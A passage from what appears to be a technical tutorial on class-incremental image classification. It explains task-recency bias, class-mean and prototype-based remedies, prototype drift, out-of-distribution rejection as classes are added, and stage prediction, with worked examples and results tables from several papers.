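10. **Compare with ordinary adversarial training on the same network.** An undefended network scores close to zero under a strong attack, so almost any defence looks good beside it.

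## Adding new classes without favouring the latest ones

A classifier in use often has to learn new classes, such as a part a factory has just started to make. Retraining on all the images would work, but the builder may no longer have the old ones. *Class-incremental learning* instead trains the classifier in stages, each using images of some new classes and at most a few stored images of the old ones. The finished classifier must choose among all the classes. Classifiers trained this way assign too many inputs to the classes they learned last. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, call this *task-recency bias*.

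### How the bias arises

Suppose a classifier has one old class and one new class and gives both a logit of 2 for some input, so each has a probability of 50%. The next training image has the same logits and belongs to the new class. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a class's offset b_k is p_k − 1 if k is the true class and p_k otherwise. A step of size 1 therefore lowers the old class's offset by 0.5 and raises the new class's by 0.5. The logits become 1.5 and 2.5, and the new class's probability rises to 73%.

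The offsets apply to every input, so an old-class image whose logits were both 2 now also gets 73% for the new class. A second step on the same new image raises this to 82%. The weight updates have a similar effect. Each step subtracts a multiple of the new image's embedding from the old class's weights. Embeddings from ReLU networks often contain no negative numbers, so the embedding of an old-class image usually has a positive dot product with the new image's embedding, and its logit for the old class falls too.

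In ordinary training, images of an old class push its logit back up, but a stage that contains only new classes has no such images. Storing a few old images helps but does not restore the balance, because the average push on a class's offset is zero only when the class's average predicted probability equals its share of the training images. Suppose CIFAR-100 arrives in ten stages of ten classes and the builder keeps 2,000 old images. In the last stage, each of the 90 old classes has about 22 images, while each new class has 500. The classifier learns to treat a new class as about 22 times as likely as an old one, even though they are equally common at test time.

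Masana and colleagues measured the effect in this setting. Accuracy was 80.7% after the first stage. When they simply continued training on each new set of classes, accuracy over all 100 classes ended at 7.9%, about what a classifier would score if it got 80% of the last ten classes right and all the others wrong. Freezing the old classes' output weights raised final accuracy to 10.1%, and replaying 2,000 stored images raised it to 37.9%.

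The output layer causes only part of the loss in accuracy on old classes. Training on new classes also overwrites features used to recognise the old ones. And because classes from different stages never appear together during training, the network may never learn what distinguishes them.

### Classifying by the nearest class mean

A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class mean, like a simple prototype head, has no offsets or output weights that training on new classes could lower for the old ones. Each class gets one mean, whether it has 20 images or 500, and having more images doesn't make a class more likely to be chosen. The mean of 20 images is less accurate, with a standard error of about 22% of the class's spread, compared with 4.5% for 500 images.

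iCaRL, a well-known method from 2017, uses this rule. It trains an ordinary output layer, but then discards that layer and classifies by the nearest mean of the stored images. Masana and colleagues compared it with other ways of reducing the bias, using CIFAR-100 in five stages of 20 classes and 2,000 stored images.

| Method | Treatment of the output layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | None | 40.9% |
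| iCaRL | Replaces it with class means | 43.5% |
| IL2M | Rescales old-class probabilities using stored averages | 45.6% |
| BiC | Fits a scale and an offset for the new logits on held-out images | 45.7% |
| LUCIR | Uses cosines, so the length of a class's weights has no effect | 47.3% |
| EEIL | Trains again on equal numbers of images per class | 47.6% |

Using class means removed most of the bias but gave the lowest accuracy of the five corrected methods. LUCIR and EEIL had the highest accuracy, although they still favoured recent classes. A classifier with no recency bias can still confuse classes, so a builder needs to check accuracy as well as bias.

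The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class means, because iCaRL also uses *distillation*, which trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs. Masana and colleagues found that adding distillation to plain replay lowered final accuracy from 37.9% to 30.8% in the ten-stage setting. The ranking also depends on the data. On full ImageNet in 25 stages, BiC and iCaRL did best, at 32.4% and 30.2%, while LUCIR did worse than plain replay.

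Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, made a cleaner comparison by training one network with replay and changing only the prediction rule. They also measured the *stability gap*, which is the largest drop in accuracy on an old stage while the network learns a new one, as a share of its accuracy before the new stage. Networks often recover part of this loss later in the new stage. The table gives final accuracy first and the stability gap second.

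| Data | Ordinary output layer | Means of stored images | Means of all old images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 stages | 25.5% / 54.0% | 35.2% / 23.9% | 38.8% / 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 stages | 21.0% / 63.0% | 31.1% / 25.4% | 36.1% / 22.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 5 stages | 40.5% / 61.6% | 52.2% / 29.9% | 57.4% / 28.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 stages | 32.4% / 49.2% | 45.0% / 20.0% | 51.2% / 12.1% |

The last column is a limit that is unreachable in practice, because computing its means requires every old image. With the same embeddings, the ordinary output layer had a stability gap two to four times as large. Łapacz and colleagues conclude that the output layer causes most of the instability, and report that class means also reduce recency bias.

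The accuracy gain of about ten points may be specific to the study's training recipe. Its plain replay reached 25.5% on CIFAR-100 in five stages, while Masana and colleagues got 40.9% with the same number of stages and stored images but a different network. Even the study's class means scored below 40.9%.

### Stale prototypes

Class means avoid the bias in the output layer, but they depend on the embedding, which changes as the network learns. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with an old class's prototype at 0 and a new class's at 4. If training on the new class moves the old class's images to 2.5, they are 2.5 from their stored prototype and 1.5 from the new one, so the classifier assigns them to the new class. Recomputing the old mean would fix this *prototype drift*, but that requires old images, which iCaRL keeps.

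Freezing the network after the first stage prevents drift, but it can bias the classifier towards the first classes instead. In *PASS++*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 40 CIFAR-100 classes, froze it, and added the other 60 classes by representing each as the mean of its features. Accuracy was 66.4% on the first 40 classes and 31.0% on the added ones. Training the first stage on rotated copies of each image, with each rotation as a separate class, gave more general features and raised accuracy on the added classes to 46.9%.

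The distillation loss limits drift by penalising the distance between the embeddings that the old and new networks give to the same new-class image. It doesn't eliminate drift, and too strong a penalty prevents the network from learning the new classes.

### Adding noise to stored prototypes

A builder who can't keep old images can still use prototypes to train an ordinary output layer. PASS, an earlier method by Zhu and colleagues, stores one mean μ_k per class and creates artificial embeddings around it:

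$$\tilde{z}_k = \mu_k + r\,e$$

Here e is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, and r² is the average variance per coordinate of the real embeddings in the first stage. Training mixes these artificial embeddings with real embeddings of the new classes, so some training examples push the old classes' logits up again. For 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, storing the prototypes takes about 50,000 numbers, while storing ten images per class would take 150 million.

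Zhu and colleagues point out that a Gaussian may not match the shape of a class, and that many of the artificial embeddings carry little information about the boundary between classes. In 512 dimensions, the noise typically moves a point about 22.6r from its prototype, but only about r towards any particular neighbouring class. PASS++ therefore adds harder examples. It mixes 70% of each old prototype with 30% of the closest new-class embedding in the batch, and labels the result as the old class.

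They measured the contribution of each part on CIFAR-100, with 50 classes in the first stage and ten further stages of five classes.

| Training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distillation only | 8.5% |
| Plus noisy prototypes | 39.8% |
| Plus rotated images as extra classes | 49.0% |
| Plus mixed examples | 55.3% |
| Plus averaging over four rotations of each test image | 57.7% |

Noisy prototypes made the largest difference, but this test doesn't compare them with plain prototypes. The test also starts with half the classes, so the network has good features before any new class arrives. When 100 ImageNet classes arrived in five equal stages, PASS++ ended at 48.8%, against 65.9% for DER, which stores images and enlarges the network at each stage.

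In *Condensed Prototype Replay for Class Incremental Learning*, Kong, Zong and colleagues (2023) ran PASS with and without the noise to test its effect, using equal stages. Accuracy is the average over stages, and forgetting is the average loss of accuracy on earlier classes.

| Data | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy without | Forgetting with noise | Forgetting without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 stages | 60.3% | 59.0% | 23.7% | 28.1% |
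| CIFAR-100, 10 stages | 51.9% | 55.5% | 18.8% | 29.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 stages | 45.9% | 48.2% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 stages | 40.2% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.0% |

Noise reduced forgetting every time but lowered accuracy in three of the four settings. This is probably because noisy copies enlarge the regions of the old classes, which protects accuracy on those classes but lowers it on the new ones. The noise may also fit badly here because r comes from a first stage with few classes.

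Kong and colleagues' method, YONO, moves each prototype to a dense part of its class, pulls the class's images towards it, and replays the bare prototype. An extension, YONO+, adds artificial embeddings at roughly the same angles from the prototype as real ones, which raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points in the same four settings. Artificial embeddings can therefore help if they match the real spread of the class, but a builder should compare them with bare prototypes first.

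Noise can't correct drift, as Gao, Zhao and Fu (2026), in *DiAPR*, point out. Noisy copies of a stale prototype still surround the place where the class used to be. DiAPR moves the prototypes in three steps:

1. Pair each old prototype with an embedding from the most similar new class.
2. Blend the two coordinate by coordinate. A weight w is 1 for the coordinate that varies most between old classes and 0 for the one that varies least. The result is half of (1 + w) times the old value plus (1 − w) times the new one.
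3. Apply a linear map that predicts the new network's embeddings from the old network's. Ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients, finds this map from the new-class images.

If the old value is 2 and the new value is 6, the second step gives 2 when w is 1 and 4 when w is 0. The coordinates that best separate the old classes therefore change least.

Gao and colleagues compared the parts on CIFAR-100 with a transformer. The table gives final accuracy.

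| Old-class embeddings | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 60.8% | 57.9% | 54.7% |
| Gaussian noise and linear map | 62.8% | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| Paired blending | 63.5% | 61.7% | 58.0% |
| Paired blending and linear map | 64.6% | 62.2% | 58.6% |

Adding the linear map to Gaussian noise improved results by two to three points, which supports the claim that stale prototypes were part of the problem. However, DiAPR also uses the map to soften its distillation loss, so not all of that gain comes from moving the prototypes. The map may also be wrong for old classes whose embeddings lie far from those of the new classes, because it is trained only on new-class images.

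### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs as classes change

The same imbalance affects rejection. *OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) combined four class-incremental methods with 15 OOD detectors and tested all 60 combinations on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using six OOD datasets for each. As more stages were added, the detectors rejected more images of old classes, because these got lower confidence than many OOD images. They also accepted more OOD images, because the classifiers gave these high confidence for the newest classes.

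The offset example predicts the second error, because raising a new class's offset raises its logit for every input, familiar or not. The four methods had AUROCs between 69% and 75% on CIFAR-100, averaged over stages and detectors. Detection got worse quickly in the first few stages and then levelled off, while classification accuracy kept falling. Higher accuracy was associated with better detection on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet-1K.

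A single rejection threshold can hide damage to old classes. Suppose a builder sets it to reject 5% of held-out images from the latest stage, and it also rejects 40% of old-class images. With 90 old classes and ten new ones, all equally common, it rejects 36.5% of known-class images overall. The builder should keep a few held-out images of every class, never replay them in training, and report the rejection rate for each stage separately.

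Miao and colleagues also propose a remedy, Bi-directional Energy Regularization, which trains a separate output layer for detection. It blends images from two different new classes to make artificial outliers and trains the layer to give them high energy. For old classes, it trains the layer to give low energy to stored images blended with only 0.2% of a new-class image, so in effect it trains on the stored images. The method doesn't make outliers from old-class images because the stored images typically lie near the centres of their classes, and outliers made from them would severely shrink the old classes' regions.

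On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.6 to 3.8 points higher than the plain energy score's. Its average AUROC was the best for every class-incremental method, but detection was still poor, with AUROCs of 72% to 77%.

Artificial outliers gave mixed results in the same benchmark. Compared with the energy score, NPOS, which creates outliers at the edge of the known embeddings, raised the AUROC from 70.4% to 73.2% for iCaRL but lowered it from 69.8% to 67.0% for BiC.

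OVOR keeps no old images, so the outputs for one stage are never trained to stay low on images from another. To compensate, it creates outliers around the current stage's embeddings and trains the classifier to separate them from the real embeddings. This tightens the region where the stage's outputs are high, so images from other stages should be less likely to fall inside it.

### Working out which stage an input belongs to

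OOD detection can also help to classify known inputs. The probability of class j from stage t splits into two factors:

$$P(j \mid x) = P(j \mid x, t)\,P(t \mid x)$$

The first factor is usually easy to estimate because the classes of a stage were trained together. The second requires deciding whether x belongs to stage t or to another stage, which is an OOD detection problem with stage t as the known data. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that, unlike in ordinary OOD detection, the unfamiliar inputs come from the other stages, and the builder has stored images from those stages.

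Lin and colleagues compare how common an input x is in stage t with how common it is in the other stages. In their example, the embedding is a single number, and both stage t and the other stages follow Gaussians centred at 0, with a variance of 1 for stage t and 0.01 for the others. An input at 0 more likely belongs to one of the other stages, because their density there is ten times as high, but a distance score would assign it to stage t because it lies at that stage's centre. An input at 1 is far more likely to belong to stage t.

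Their method, TPL, estimates this ratio with the score

$$S_t(x) = \alpha M_t(x) + d_t(x)$$

where M_t is the inverse of the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean in stage t, d_t is the distance to the k-th nearest stored image from other stages, and α puts the two terms on a similar scale. TPL combines this with the highest logit for stage t, and a softmax over the stages turns the results into probabilities. Each stage has its own part of a shared network, which later stages can't overwrite, so its class means don't drift.

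Lin and colleagues tested TPL with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet without the classes that resembled the test classes. Averaged over five settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, TPL's final accuracy was 76.2%. The next-best method reached 73.7%, iCaRL 66.1%, and training on all the classes at once 81.3%. The same network without a special stage score reached 63.4%. Using only the highest logit as that score raised accuracy to 68.7%, and using only the likelihood ratio raised it to 71.3%. Halving the number of stored images lowered accuracy by less than a point. Without pretraining, TPL averaged 57.5%, which was still the best result but only 3.3 points ahead of DER.

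TPL doesn't reject inputs that belong to no stage, because the stage probabilities always sum to one. It also divides the scores by 0.05 before the softmax, which exaggerates small differences. With two stages, scores of 0.3 and 0.2 become 6 and 4, and the first stage gets a probability of 88%. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs requires a separate threshold on the raw scores.

### Adding a noise class to staged training

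The offset calculation suggests that a noise class should also be over-predicted if it is trained last and on its own. This is inferred from the mechanism, not measured. When a noise output is added to a finished classifier and trained only on outliers, every step raises the noise logit and lowers the known ones. As in the earlier example, an image from a known class with logits of 2 for both that class and the noise class would get 73% for the noise class after one step.

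Training too heavily on outliers should have a similar effect even if known images are present, because the probability that an ideal classifier gives the noise class rises with the outliers' share of the training weight. A classifier that picks the most probable class would then reject some images that probably belong to a known class.

Some indirect evidence fits this account. OpenCIL's detectors wrongly rejected old-class images, though because of low confidence rather than a noise class. Rashid and colleagues added a noise class to finished classifiers with little loss of accuracy, so adding one late need not do harm. Including images of every known class in each batch would probably guard against harm.

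A noise class trained in the first stage has the opposite problem. If later stages contain no outliers, it becomes an old class, and its logit will probably fall while those of the new classes rise. The classifier would then accept more and more unfamiliar inputs, so the builder should replay outliers along with stored images. The outlier data also need checking at each stage, because a fox image used as an outlier in the first stage is mislabelled once "fox" becomes a known class.

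TPL avoids both problems. The model for each new stage has an extra output for stored images from earlier stages. This output helps shape the embedding, but TPL does not use it to classify. If a noise class does make the reject decision, a builder can measure the bias after each stage by counting how many held-out images of each known class the model rejects.
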